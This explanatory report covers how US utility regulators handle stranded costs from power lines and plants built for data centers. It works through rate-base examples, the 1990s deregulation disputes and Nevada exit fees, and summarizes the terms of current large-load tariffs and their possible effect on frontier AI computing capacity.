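# Stranded cost rules for data centers and their effect on frontier AI computing capacity

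## How utility costs are recovered and how they become stranded

Electric utilities in the United States are building power lines, substations and power plants for data centers. A power line lasts for decades, and its owner recovers the cost from customers gradually over that time. A data center often needs power within 12 to 24 months, while new generation and transmission typically take three to seven years, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026). So the utility has to commit money before anyone knows whether the data center will open, how much power it will draw or how long it will stay. If the customer never comes or leaves early, most of the cost remains unrecovered. A stranded cost is the unrecovered part of a prudent utility investment that the expected customers no longer pay for.

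Many state regulators have responded with large-load tariffs, which set rates and contract terms for very large customers, often those above 25 to 150 megawatts (MW). For scale, a large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). Under these tariffs, customers commit to years of payments whether or not they use the power. The tariffs matter for AI as well as for household bills because these customers include the large computing sites where companies train the most capable AI models, known as frontier training capacity.

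### From investment to bill

A regulated utility usually has a monopoly in its territory, so a state commission sets its prices. It does this in a rate case, a proceeding with evidence and expert witnesses, and most of the argument is over one number: the revenue requirement, or the total that the utility may collect in a year. The basic formula in *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018) is

$$\text{revenue requirement} = \text{rate base} \times \text{rate of return} + \text{operating expenses}$$

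The rate base is what the utility originally paid for its wires and plants, minus accumulated depreciation, with some adjustments for items such as working capital. Customers repay depreciation dollar for dollar as an expense. They also pay a return on the remaining balance to cover interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. The guide's sample calculation combines 45% common equity at 10%, 45% long-term debt at 7%, and small amounts of preferred equity and short-term debt, for an overall rate of return of 8.30%.

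For a utility to recover an investment's cost from customers, the investment generally has to be prudent and "used and useful", meaning that it is in service and that customers would face higher costs or worse service without it. The utility bears the burden of proof, but commissions often presume that it has met both tests unless someone produces contrary evidence. Investors accept a modest return on a fairly safe asset. The Supreme Court's 1923 *Bluefield* decision entitles them to a fair return but not to the returns of speculative ventures, which gives utilities a decent argument against carrying a speculative customer's risk.

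Xie and colleagues write the movement of the rate base from one year to the next as

$$RB_{y+1} = RB_y + I_y - \delta_y - \rho_y$$

where $RB_y$ is the rate base in year $y$, $I_y$ is new plant, $\delta_y$ is depreciation and $\rho_y$ is plant that the utility retires or writes off. Nothing here depends on whether the customer who prompted the investment is still around. The balance falls through depreciation or a write-off, and by no other route.

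Someone then has to divide the revenue requirement. Cost allocation is the step in which regulators split it among broad classes of customer, such as households, shops and factories; RAP, a nonprofit that advises regulators, describes the task as finding an equitable division of a set amount. Regulators sort costs into buckets (transmission, distribution, generation and so on) and give each class a share of each bucket:

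$$RR_{c,y} = \sum_{k} \alpha_{c,k,y}\, C_{k,y}, \qquad \sum_{c} \alpha_{c,k,y} = 1$$

$C_{k,y}$ is the cost in bucket $k$, and $\alpha_{c,k,y}$ is the share that falls on class $c$, often based on how much power that class uses when the whole system peaks. The condition on the right means the shares always add up to one, so when a large customer drops out of the calculation, everyone else's shares grow.

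The largest data centers connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines and normally pay nothing toward neighborhood wires. Their transmission and generation costs are pooled with everyone else's. Xie and colleagues point out that traditional regulation doesn't systematically separate new costs from old ones within a customer class, so even a data center that stays permanently can cause a cost shift (a cost caused by one group of customers and paid by another). Average rates can also fall if the new equipment is modest and the customer uses a lot of power, because the utility's fixed costs are spread over more sales.

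### A line whose only customer leaves

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a line with a 40-year life to serve a single data center, which closes at the end of year 8. Straight-line depreciation reduces the balance by $25 million a year, or $200 million over the eight years, leaving $800 million.

The table applies the 8.30% return to the balance at the start of each year and ignores taxes and maintenance. It also assumes that the data center pays the whole cost of the line through its rates until it leaves. That is generous, because ordinary pooling would already have put some of the cost on other customers.

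| $ million | Year 1 | Year 8 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at start of year | 1,000 | 825 | 800 |
| Return at 8.30% | 83.0 | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| Depreciation | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Charge for the year | 108.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| Who pays | Data center | Data center | Remaining customers |

By the time it closes, the data center has paid about $806 million, but $606 million of that was return and only $200 million went toward the investment itself. If the remaining customers take over the payments, they pay about $1.9 billion over the next 32 years. Discounted at the same 8.30%, those payments are worth $800 million on the day the data center closes, which equals the undepreciated balance. That balance is therefore the right measure of the cost shifted to them. If one million households cover 45% of transmission costs, each pays about $41 in year 9.

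The remaining customers pay by default because of how rate cases work. Rates stay fixed until the next case, so the utility's shareholders absorb the missing revenue at first. When the utility files again, it has the same line to pay for and lower sales, so the allocation formula shifts more of the line's cost to the remaining customers. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents ratepayers, warned state legislators of this in 2025, in testimony quoted in the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026). The New Mexico commission says the same holds under its own current policies.

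Commissions have several options. According to the New Mexico commission, they typically let the utility record the stranded cost as a regulatory asset, which permits it to collect the cost through future rates, perhaps after a review of whether the spending was prudent. Some states allow securitization, in which bonds replace the utility's own financing and customers repay the bondholders. At an assumed bond rate of 5%, the $66.4 million return in year 9 would drop to $40 million, but customers would still owe the $800 million. Faster depreciation helps more if it starts early. On a 20-year schedule, the data center would have left $600 million unrecovered instead of $800 million. A commission might also find that the line is no longer "used and useful" and remove it from the rate base, in which case shareholders would bear the loss.

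How much of the $800 million is stranded depends on who else can use the line. One standard measure of stranded cost in the New Mexico survey is the sunk cost minus the present value of what the asset will still earn. If a new customer takes over half the line and pays half its charges, the stranded cost is $400 million. A line to a busy suburb would probably leave much less cost stranded than a line to an empty field.

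### Who owns the power plants

Utilities usually own the lines but not always the power plants. In some states, including Louisiana, they own both, and a plant that a utility builds for a data center goes into the rate base like any other investment. Entergy Louisiana is adding three gas-fired units totaling about 2.26 GW, and up to 1.5 GW of solar, for Meta's Hyperion campus, and Xie and colleagues report that Meta has agreed by contract to cover their revenue requirement. If Meta stopped paying, the calculation for the $1 billion line would apply to the gas plants too.

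In other states, customers buy power from competing suppliers. A large customer signs a contract with a generator, and if the contract is broken, the loss falls mainly on the two of them. In Texas, the 1.2 GW campus in Abilene that OpenAI is developing with the data center builder Crusoe combines a grid connection with generation the developer procures, including about 360 MW of permitted gas turbines on the site. Several states mix the two systems. Virginia lets customers with demand above 5 MW choose their supplier, while Michigan caps such choice at 10% of a utility's sales (Kahrl and Frick 2026, *Speed to Power*).

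Buying power in a market limits stranded generation costs but doesn't protect other customers from higher prices. More demand raises the wholesale price for everyone, and a forecast of more demand can raise it too. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power plants commit in advance to be available. Xie and colleagues explain that a forecast that is too high raises both the amount the operator buys and the price. Customers can then pay more because of a data center that hasn't been built, even if no utility has built anything to serve it. This shifts costs to other customers but doesn't strand them, and requiring a data center to make minimum payments for a power line does little to prevent it.

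### Who decides what

State commissions set retail rates and approve large-load tariffs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. A data center on a high-voltage line is subject to both state and FERC regulation. FERC oversees the rates for the transmission network, which is often shared across a region, and the state then decides how its customers split their part of the cost.

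In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large loads. The orders set out federal protections against cost shifts among transmission customers, but FERC left it to the states to prevent shifts among retail customers. It also left the states authority over retail sales and over the choice and siting of power plants. States also decide who may legally sell electricity to data centers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026). White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026), a law firm's account of the orders, reports that FERC claimed no new jurisdiction over the connections themselves.

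PJM runs the regional grid and the capacity auctions and plans new transmission, but it does not set retail rates. It influences data center costs largely through its demand forecast, which PJM's *Planning* describes as an input to both capacity purchases and transmission plans. PJM has no data center queue of its own. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains that it relies on utilities to submit forecast adjustments for large customers, which it then vets.

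The boundary between federal and state authority is not settled. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation, saying the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM had already said that a separate plan, to buy extra generating capacity, would work only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). So neither federal rules nor a grid operator can fully protect those customers without the states. If a state commission does nothing, the default in the $1 billion example still applies.

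### Why requests overstate what will be built

This would be easier if utilities knew which data centers were coming, but their load queues, the lists of customers waiting for a utility to study and connect their projects, are a poor guide. According to Kahrl and Frick, the queue at Oncor, a Texas utility, had passed 180 GW by May 2026, more than the 154 GW peak of the entire PJM system.

Part of the excess comes from duplicate requests. A developer that needs one site has good reason to request power from several utilities and build where it gets the fastest answer. Xie and colleagues call this rational risk management. They compare it with the practice of wind, solar and storage developers, who also file in several queues and have historically brought fewer than a quarter of their projects into operation. Because each utility counts the data center as a plausible customer, their combined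 forecasts count it several times.

Other requests come from companies that build data centers to lease and seek power before they have a tenant, because a site with power is much easier to lease. Where a place in the queue costs little more than a study fee, a developer can also cheaply hold one for land that might become valuable. Requests are usually called speculative load if the project lacks a firm site, financing or tenant, or if the developer has applied to several utilities at once.

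Data centers that get built also use less power than they requested and start later than planned. *Large Load Tariffs and Load Forecasting* (Navarro and Knoll, 2026) cites Texas data in which data centers in service peaked at an average of 49.8% of the megawatts they had originally requested, and projects ran an average of 180 days late. Duplicate requests widen the gap between requested and actual demand. A developer that files for 500 MW with three utilities adds 1,500 MW to their queues and may end up using about 250 MW.

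A developer's strong finances don't guarantee that a project will be built either. Navarro and Knoll note that Microsoft reportedly canceled up to 2 GW of planned capacity in early 2025, and that the developer Tract dropped a 30-building proposal near Phoenix amid local opposition, water constraints and permitting problems.

Forecasters discount large-load requests for the chance that a project fails, for likely delay, for a slow start and for actual use below the request. Even so, PJM's 2026 forecast included 39 GW of large-load adjustments by 2030. After utilities cut their large-load forecasts, PJM's planned purchase of extra capacity could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Two weeks later, consumer advocates and PJM's independent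 market monitor were asking PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### Whose credit stands behind the request

A 15-year promise to pay is only as reliable as the company that makes it. Large cloud firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon have the strongest balance sheets, as does Meta, which builds on the same scale for its own use. But the parent company doesn't always sign the contract. Meta's electricity contract in New Mexico, for instance, is in the name of a subsidiary, Greater Kudu LLC. A subsidiary may own little beyond the site, so a utility that wants to rely on the parent's credit needs a guarantee from the parent.

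Google belongs to this group and is also a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. Other frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing. When they sign power contracts themselves, their ability to pay depends on their revenue and their investors' willingness to keep funding them. When they rent, the utility's customer is the company they rent from, and the utility may have no claim on the developer.

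The landlord is often a leasing developer, which typically sets up a separate company for each project and borrows against the tenant's lease. The project company's credit depends largely on the tenant's, and it is weak before there is a tenant. Specialist AI cloud firms, which rent out AI chips by the hour or on long contracts, tend to borrow heavily against the chips and those contracts. If demand for AI computing fell, their income and the market for their empty buildings would fall at the same time.

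A Maryland bill that died in committee in 2025 would have required collateral (cash or a guarantee that secures future payments) equal to half of a data center's minimum charges over the full contract. Customers could have had this waived if they had credit ratings of at least A− from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and liquid funds above ten times the collateral. The biggest technology companies could plausibly qualify for the waiver, but a new developer that leases out data centers almost certainly couldn't, even if it planned the same building in the same place.

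### Two open questions

Large-load tariffs can fail to move the risk to the companies that ask for power, even when those companies honor their contracts. Xie and colleagues put typical commitments at 10 to 20 years. On the 40-year line in the example, a customer that pays every bill for 15 years and then leaves would owe nothing, but $625 million of the line's cost would remain unrecovered. Navarro and Knoll see the same mismatch between utilities' long planning horizons and shorter contracts as a possible source of stranded investment. Whether the tariffs move the risk therefore depends on the length of the contract, the strength of the credit behind it, and whether anyone else wants the line afterwards.

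The rules may also affect how much frontier training capacity companies build, and where and when they build it. Collateral and long commitments raise the cost of a site, which may shut out financially weaker firms or push projects toward other states or their own power plants. But if the rules clear speculative projects out of the queue, a frontier developer with money and a real site could get power sooner.

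## The historical record: the 1990s stranded cost disputes and later exit fees

US regulators have already had one long dispute over who pays for power plants built for demand that didn't arrive. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year for decades before 1973, and utilities ordered large plants, many of them nuclear, assuming that growth would continue. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to less than half that rate, while inflation, high interest rates and new safety requirements raised the cost of finishing the reactors. The Congressional Budget Office's mid-1980s review, *Financial Condition of the U.S. Electric Utility Industry*, traced utilities' shortage of cash partly to the overestimate of demand and partly to construction costs.

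The worst failure came in the Pacific Northwest. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities, set out to build five reactors, and its estimate of the total cost rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. Eighty-eight local utilities had signed take-or-pay contracts for plants 4 and 5, which required them to pay even if the plants never produced power. The agency abandoned both plants in 1982. A year later the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign such contracts, and the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The contracts had put the risk on the customers of the 88 utilities, but after the ruling the bondholders bore it.

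Shareholders of private utilities could lose too. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, and its partners canceled four planned reactors in 1980. The Pennsylvania commission let Duquesne collect its share of the spending, about $35 million, from customers over ten years. The state's consumer advocate objected that a state law barred charges for plants that had never entered service, and Pennsylvania's highest court agreed. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989) the US Supreme Court let that result stand. The justices held that the Constitution protects a utility's overall return and doesn't guarantee recovery of each prudent investment. The disputed money was less than 1% of Duquesne's yearly revenue. They also warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched rate-setting methods back and forth so that investors bore the losses on bad investments and never kept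 the gains on good ones. Both sides of the 1990s dispute quoted the decision.

### How competition exposed the costs

Utilities did finish many of the expensive plants, and regulators put them in the rate base. Customers paid higher bills because they had no other supplier, so the utilities kept recovering their costs.

Cheaper power ended this arrangement. By the 1990s a combined-cycle gas turbine, which reuses its own waste heat, didn't have to be large to produce electricity for less than many utilities charged. In 1996 FERC made utilities open their transmission lines to competing generators, and states began letting households and businesses choose a supplier. A utility that cut its price to match the market could no longer cover the cost of its older plants.

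Basheda, Chodorow and colleagues (1998), in *The FERC, Stranded Cost Recovery, and Municipalization*, give a simple case. A utility spends $50 million on a plant and expects regulated rates to return all of it. On the day it finishes the plant, regulators announce that the plant must sell into a competitive market, where its future profits are worth $40 million today. The stranded cost is $10 million. The plant may run exactly as much as it would have done before, since the loss comes entirely from the lower price. (With the $1 billion line to a closed data center, by contrast, the loss comes from a missing customer.)

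Utilities' contracts to buy power added about as much to stranded costs as their generating plants did. A 1978 federal law required utilities to buy power from small independent producers and left each state to set the price. Some states assumed that oil would cost as much as $100 a barrel, according to *Electric Utilities*, a Congressional Budget Office paper (Cohen 1998). Oil averaged less than $15 a barrel in 1998. Utilities also held regulatory assets, which became worthless if the commission stopped setting the rates meant to repay them. Cohen cites figures from the consulting firm Resource Data International that attribute 36% of stranded costs nationally to generating plants, 33% to regulatory assets and 30% to power contracts.

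Estimates of total stranded costs ran from $10 billion to $500 billion, with most between $100 billion and $200 billion. In 1996, the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated $136 billion for 116 utilities. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated $72 billion to $104 billion, lower mainly because it subtracted the taxes that utilities would save by writing off the losses. Resource Data International estimated $122 billion after subtracting the gains on utilities' good assets from the losses on their bad ones. Without these offsets, its estimate was $202 billion, including $86 billion from nuclear plants, as the firm reported in Public Utilities Fortnightly. The offsets matter because some old, mostly paid-off plants stood to earn more in a market than regulators had allowed them.

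Cohen thought the Moody's and Resource Data figures were too high because they left out the higher prices that some plants would earn at peak hours. All of these figures were forecasts that depended on the future price of power, which the industry had already misjudged once.

### FERC's formula

FERC opened the transmission lines with *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), usually called Order 888. It expected the order to save $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year. The order also let a utility seek stranded costs from a wholesale customer that used the newly opened lines to buy power elsewhere. Most of these customers were towns and cooperatives that bought power in bulk and resold it locally. FERC applied the same procedure to municipalization, in which a town takes over the local wires from a private utility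 and begins buying its own power.

A utility first had to prove that it had incurred costs because it reasonably expected to keep serving that customer. FERC judged this case by case. If the contract let the customer leave after a notice period, FERC presumed that the utility had not expected to serve the customer beyond that period, unless the utility proved otherwise. Many utilities asked FERC to presume the opposite for retail customers, whom they had a legal duty to serve, but FERC refused.

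A utility that failed this test still had the cost on its books. FERC (1996) anticipated that the utility would ask to spread the cost among its remaining customers, and declined to say in advance whether it would approve the request.

For a utility that passed, FERC calculated the departing customer's stranded cost obligation (SCO) as

$$SCO = (RSE - CMVE) \times L$$

- $RSE$, the revenue stream estimate, is the average yearly revenue from the customer over its last three years, minus the part that paid for transmission. (The customer would go on paying for transmission separately.)
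- $CMVE$, the competitive market value estimate, is the yearly value of the power that the customer no longer takes. The customer could choose between the utility's own estimate of what it would get for that power and the yearly cost of the customer's new supply contract.
- $L$ is the number of years for which the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer.

FERC wanted the result as a present value, which means discounting the later years.

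Suppose a town has been paying its utility $12 million a year, including $2 million for transmission, so RSE is $10 million. If the utility expects to resell the power for $7 million a year, it loses $3 million a year. With an L of five years, the undiscounted total is $15 million, and at a discount rate of 8% the town owes about $12 million. It would owe $5.4 million with an L of two years and $20.1 million with ten. The charge therefore depended heavily on L, which both sides had to argue about. One cooperative, Central Montana, complained to FERC that after it gave notice under a five-year clause, its supplier demanded stranded costs for nine years beyond the end of service.

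FERC capped the yearly difference at what the customer had been contributing to the utility's fixed costs. In the example, if fuel and other variable costs make up $4.5 million of the $10 million, the cap is $5.5 million a year. If the market value of the power fell to $4 million, the town would owe $5.5 million for each year instead of $6 million.

The choice between the two values of CMVE was less generous to the customer in practice than it looks. If the town uses the price of its new contract, it pays $7 million a year to the new supplier and $3 million to the old one, which adds up to the $10 million it paid before. It saves nothing until the five years are up. To save money sooner, it has to buy power for less than the utility's estimate or resell the released power itself, as FERC also allowed, for more than that estimate.

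FERC set a departing customer's stranded cost charge once and didn't adjust it afterwards. *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access* (Order 888-A), FERC's 1997 response to objections, defended this by arguing that a customer can't decide whether to switch without knowing what switching will cost. That is a fair point, but a fixed charge leaves someone paying for the forecast error. State regulators and small utilities had also complained that growth in a utility's demand would probably bring the "stranded" plant back into use, and that the formula gave the departing customer no credit for this.

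Others attacked the formula for rewarding inefficiency. Maloney, McCormick and McGowan (1996), in *Stranded Cost Recovery*, called the order a sham and said that it measured lost revenue, although an asset's value depends on cash flow. Cohen similarly argued that a utility with unusually high running costs would recover those as well. FERC answered that its cap limited recovery to fixed costs, but the cap would not prevent this in the example above. If the same utility were less efficient and spent $5.5 million on fuel and operations instead of $4.5 million, its rates would bring in $11 million, and the town would owe $4 million a year instead of $3 million, still well under the cap.

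Large industrial customers raised an objection more relevant to data centers. They argued that guaranteed recovery removed risks that the utility's return already compensated it for, including the risk of a customer going bankrupt. FERC replied that the bankruptcy risk remained because it let customers pay over several years, and a customer that failed in that time would leave the utility with uncollected costs.

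The scheme was temporary and covered only contracts signed by July 11, 1994. The codified rule, FERC's *Recovery of stranded costs by public utilities and transmitting utilities* (2012), bars any claim under a later contract unless that contract contains an exit fee or other explicit stranded cost term. Utilities that wanted protection would have to write it into their terms beforehand, as they now do in large-load tariffs.

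### What the courts allowed

Two years before Order 888, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reviewed a stranded cost charge in *Cajun Electric v. FERC* (1994). Entergy, a utility in Louisiana and neighboring states, had opened its transmission lines, but the price of using them included a charge for generation that its former customers no longer bought. The court compared this to a tying arrangement, in which a monopolist makes people buy one product in order to get another. Former customers couldn't avoid the charge because they needed Entergy's lines to move power, and the charge might protect Entergy from competing generators. The court sent the case back to FERC to determine how much competition the charge would suppress.

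Opponents of Order 888 relied heavily on *Cajun* when they challenged the rule in *Transmission Access Policy Study Group v. FERC*. The D.C. Circuit (2000) upheld FERC's stranded cost policy except for its treatment of energy costs when the customer itself resells the power, which the court sent back to FERC for a better explanation. The court read *Cajun* as requiring FERC to weigh the harm to competition, and thought FERC had now done so. It accepted that customers would get the benefits of competition later than they otherwise might, but stressed that the charge was transitional.

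They reasoned that departing customers should pay because those customers had caused the costs. Utilities had built plants and signed contracts to serve these customers, who had no other supplier and often provided the demand forecasts themselves. A customer that stayed would have kept paying its share, so charging one that left imposed no new obligation. The court also noted that the rule "awards stranded costs to no one", since each utility still had to prove at a hearing that it had expected to keep serving the customer.

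The opponents had a decent precedent for splitting stranded costs. In the 1980s natural gas pipelines owed billions of dollars under take-or-pay contracts with gas producers, signed when everyone expected gas prices to rise. FERC let a pipeline charge its sales customers a fixed fee for part of the cost only if the pipeline absorbed a matching share of 25% to 50%, and it spread any remainder over everyone who used the pipeline. The court had approved that arrangement but declined to require it for electricity, partly because many gas customers had left before FERC dealt with the problem, and a regulator can't bill former customers retroactively. FERC could make departing electricity customers pay only because it wrote the rule before they left, which is perhaps the most useful part of the ruling for a utility with a data center in its territory.

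### California and Pennsylvania

Order 888 dealt with wholesale customers, but the larger stranded costs were in retail sales, which states regulate. At least 18 states had begun opening their retail markets by 1998, and Basheda and colleagues report that most allowed full or nearly full recovery of stranded costs. They had worked for El Paso Electric in a stranded cost case, so they weren't neutral on how to calculate these costs, but nobody seems to have disputed this count. States usually put a surcharge on every kilowatt-hour, whoever supplied the power. Rhode Island's was 2.8 cents, or $14 a month for a household using 500 kilowatt-hours.

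California passed its law in 1996 and let its three large private utilities collect roughly $28 billion through a "competition transition charge". The state froze retail rates, and the charge was whatever remained:

$$\text{transition charge} = \text{frozen rate} - \text{wholesale price} - \text{wires and billing} - \text{bond charge}$$

Suppose the frozen rate is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, wires and billing cost 4.5 cents, the bond charge is 1.5 cents and wholesale power costs 2.5 cents. The utility keeps 1.5 cents toward its stranded costs. If wholesale power rises to 4 cents, it keeps nothing. Above 4 cents, it loses money on every kilowatt-hour it sells.

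The bond charge came from securitization. Households and small businesses received a 10% rate cut in 1998. The utilities paid for it by selling about $6 billion of bonds, which the same customers then repaid, so part of the cut was in effect a loan to them.

San Diego Gas & Electric finished recovering its stranded costs in 1999, which ended its rate freeze, and many of its customers' bills doubled when wholesale prices soared in the summer of 2000. The other two utilities were still under the freeze, which was meant to protect them against low market prices. They had to buy power at the higher wholesale prices and sell it at frozen retail rates, and one of them, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. CBO's *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (2001) concluded that elements of the state's restructuring plan had turned stress in the power market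 into a crisis.

In Pennsylvania each utility settled its own case. PECO Energy, which serves Philadelphia and had large nuclear plants, reached a settlement in 1998 that let it collect $5.26 billion over 12 years, with a return of 10.75% on the unpaid balance. PECO agreed to cut rates by 8% in 1999. The settlement also allowed securitization, and PECO sold $4 billion of bonds in 1999. At an assumed bond rate of 6%, financing that $4 billion would cost $240 million in the first year, compared with $430 million at 10.75%.

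Investors accept the lower rate only if nobody can later cancel the charge that repays them, so Pennsylvania's law made the charge irrevocable. After 2000, rising natural gas prices pushed up the market price of power, and nuclear plants that had looked like a burden in 1998 became very profitable. PECO's customers still had to pay the transition charge until the end of 2010.

### Was there a bargain?

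The states mostly paid, but that does not settle whether they owed the money. William Baumol and J. Gregory Sidak argued in *Transmission Pricing and Stranded Costs in the Electric Power Industry* (1995) that full recovery is efficient. Suppose a utility charges 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 3 cents for generating the power and 3 cents for past investment. A new company that generates at 4 cents can undercut the utility, even though it uses more resources to generate the same power. If customers owe the 3 cents for past investment whichever supplier they choose, the new company can undercut the utility only by generating for less than 3 cents.

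This shows that a customer shouldn't be able to escape the charge by switching, but not that customers have to pay it. If the utility's shareholders wrote off the old investment and the utility dropped its price to 3 cents, the less efficient newcomer would still lose. Cohen made a similar point about efficiency in general, writing that many economists expected compensation to have little effect on how plants ran, as long as it didn't depend on what the utility did next, and that the choice was mostly about fairness and politics.

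The fairness argument rests on what supporters call the regulatory compact. Sidak and Daniel Spulber developed it most fully in *Deregulatory Takings and the Regulatory Contract* (1997). They argued that a utility accepted a duty to serve everyone in its territory and a ceiling on its profits in exchange for a monopoly and a chance to recover its costs. In their view, the state broke this deal by opening the wires to competitors, so it either owed damages or had taken property without compensation. The Clinton administration made a simpler version of the argument in 1996, saying that if regulators kept investors from earning high returns in good times, they shouldn't leave them with abnormally low ones when the rules changed.

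Herbert Hovenkamp replied in *The Takings Clause and Improvident Regulatory Bargains* (1999) that courts had long refused to read unwritten promises into public franchises, and that the Constitution doesn't protect investors from a deal that turned out badly. Timothy Brennan and James Boyd, in *Stranded Costs, Takings, and the Law and Economics of Implicit Contracts* (1997), were willing to treat the arrangement as a contract but pointed out that it had no clause about deregulation, so somebody had to guess what the parties would have agreed. It is not obvious that they would have agreed to full recovery, because a utility that knows it will get its money back whatever happens has little reason to check whether the demand is real.

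*Duquesne* weakens the strong form of the compact. If a state could refuse to pay for reactors that it agreed were prudent when the utility began them, investors never had more than a reasonable opportunity to recover their investment, and the market had presumably priced that in. But *Duquesne* concerned a tiny share of one company's revenue. The justices' warning about changing the rules in one direction only would have applied to a loss on the scale of the 1990s estimates. The utilities' position was also asymmetric, because some owned old plants that became more valuable under competition and few offered to give up the gain.

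The case for compensating utilities looks strongest where the government made the decision that led to the loss. Utilities signed contracts under the 1978 law because it required them to, at prices the states set. They had much more say over whether to build nuclear plants, and Cohen found the argument for compensating losses on those plants less compelling.

Supporters also claimed that if regulators refused to pay, investors would demand higher returns on everything utilities built afterwards. This claim can be partly tested against the 1980s, when state commissions refused to let utilities recover billions of dollars spent on nuclear plants. *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (Lyon and Mayo, 2005) found that utilities that suffered such a disallowance then invested less. Other utilities under the same commissions generally did not cut back, except for some with nuclear projects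 of their own. This suggests that investors and managers saw the disallowances as a penalty for badly run projects, not as a sign that the state would deny recovery of later investments too. The finding is evidence against the broad claim, though disallowing the cost of particular projects is milder than refusing to pay for a whole industry's transition.

### Did the charges keep customers from leaving?

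The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that some customers would stay with their old utility even when a competitor was cheaper. Cohen expected this problem to be worst where only departing customers paid, as with Michigan's lump-sum fee, because switching then makes sense only if the customer saves more than the fee. A surcharge on all customers doesn't penalize leaving, because those who stay pay it too.

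California had such a surcharge, and by 2000 only about 2% of its households had switched. The charge can't have been the whole reason, since households paid it whether or not they switched. The problem was that customers who left saved little more than the wholesale price of power. A retailer had to buy at about that price, so it had almost no room to offer a discount and cover its own marketing and billing. Pennsylvania gave departing customers a larger credit, and roughly half a million had switched by 2000, though many went back when wholesale prices rose above the credit. Comparing two states is weak evidence, but it suggests that a stranded cost charge slows switching mainly through how regulators calculate it.

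A data center's situation is closer to that of a large customer facing a single exit fee. A 2001 Nevada law known as 704B let big electricity users leave their utility if they brought new generation, obtained the state commission's approval and paid a fee to protect the customers who stayed. They still used the utility's wires, so the fee mainly concerned generation.

The data center company Switch was the first to apply to leave Nevada Power in the 2010s, and the commission rejected the application. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that Switch then agreed to stay with the utility for at least three years, and that its exit fee was estimated at $27 million. Three casino companies followed. Commission staff calculated what each should pay, and Utility Dive reported that the three together made up 7% of the utility's customer base.

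| Customer | Staff estimate of exit fee | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | $27 million | Rejected in 2015, approved to leave in 2016 |
| MGM Resorts | $128 million | Paid $87 million and left in 2016 |
| Las Vegas Sands | $23.9 million | Approved to leave, but stayed |
| Wynn Resorts | $16.6 million | Left in 2016, then disputed the fee |

The commission approved the casinos' departures in December 2015. All three asked it to reconsider, partly because of the cost, while its staff maintained that the fees were legal and proper (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *PUC says exit fees for major casino companies are fair* (2016)). In May 2016 MGM said it would pay the fee and leave (Associated Press, 2016). Its $87 million fee was about a third less than the staff's first figure, so the amount was still open to substantial change when MGM began the process, and a company that could wait had reason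 to contest it.

Wynn continued to contest its exit fee after leaving, telling the commission that the fee was discriminatory because it had paid about $184 per megawatt-hour and Switch had paid just under $97 (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Wynn Las Vegas argues utility exit fee is unfair*). Both were customers of the same utility, but they left under separate orders approved about a year apart, and a fee based on forecasts of power prices changes when the forecasts do. Still, the difference is hard to justify to a customer that paid nearly twice as much.

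The fees didn't stop the departures. Caesars, another casino company, later settled with the commission's staff and the state consumer advocate, and the law firm Holland & Hart described the result as a reasonable fee that Caesars could pay over time. From mid-2018, 14 more large businesses and government agencies applied to leave, according to The Nevada Independent. By then the utility, renamed NV Energy, no longer treated applications as routine. It asked for higher fees and warned in a filing, also covered by The Nevada Independent, that departures could leave costs $30.3 million higher in its next general rate case. It also offered customers better terms to stay, and many applicants withdrew. The casino SLS Las Vegas persisted and won permission to leave, and the commission voted 2–1 against NV Energy's request to reconsider.

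## What large-load tariffs require

Large-load tariffs require a developer to sign a contract before it gets power. The contract sets how many years the developer will pay, how much it owes if it uses no power, and how much it owes if it leaves early. Nevada's casinos, by contrast, learned what leaving would cost only after they had applied to leave. How well the contract protects other customers depends on the individual terms, and none of the terms removes all the risk to them.

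### How common the terms are

Halcyon's tracker of large-load tariffs listed 264 filings by August 17, 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). The total covers factories as well as data centers, and proposals as well as tariffs in force. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, analyzed 55 of the tariffs and sorted their terms into 18 elements. Eight of these, including a minimum contract length, a minimum bill and collateral, were already standard before 2025 and appear in more than two-thirds of tariffs. Five more are becoming more common: upfront payment for system studies, a fixed load ramp, conditions for resizing the contract, exit fees, and "hold harmless" clauses, which require the customer to make up any gap between what it paid and the cost of serving it.

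Contracts have also become longer. Tariffs proposed before 2025 required five years on average, and later ones required 12. Terms still range from five years at Entergy Louisiana to 20 in a proposal from El Paso Electric.

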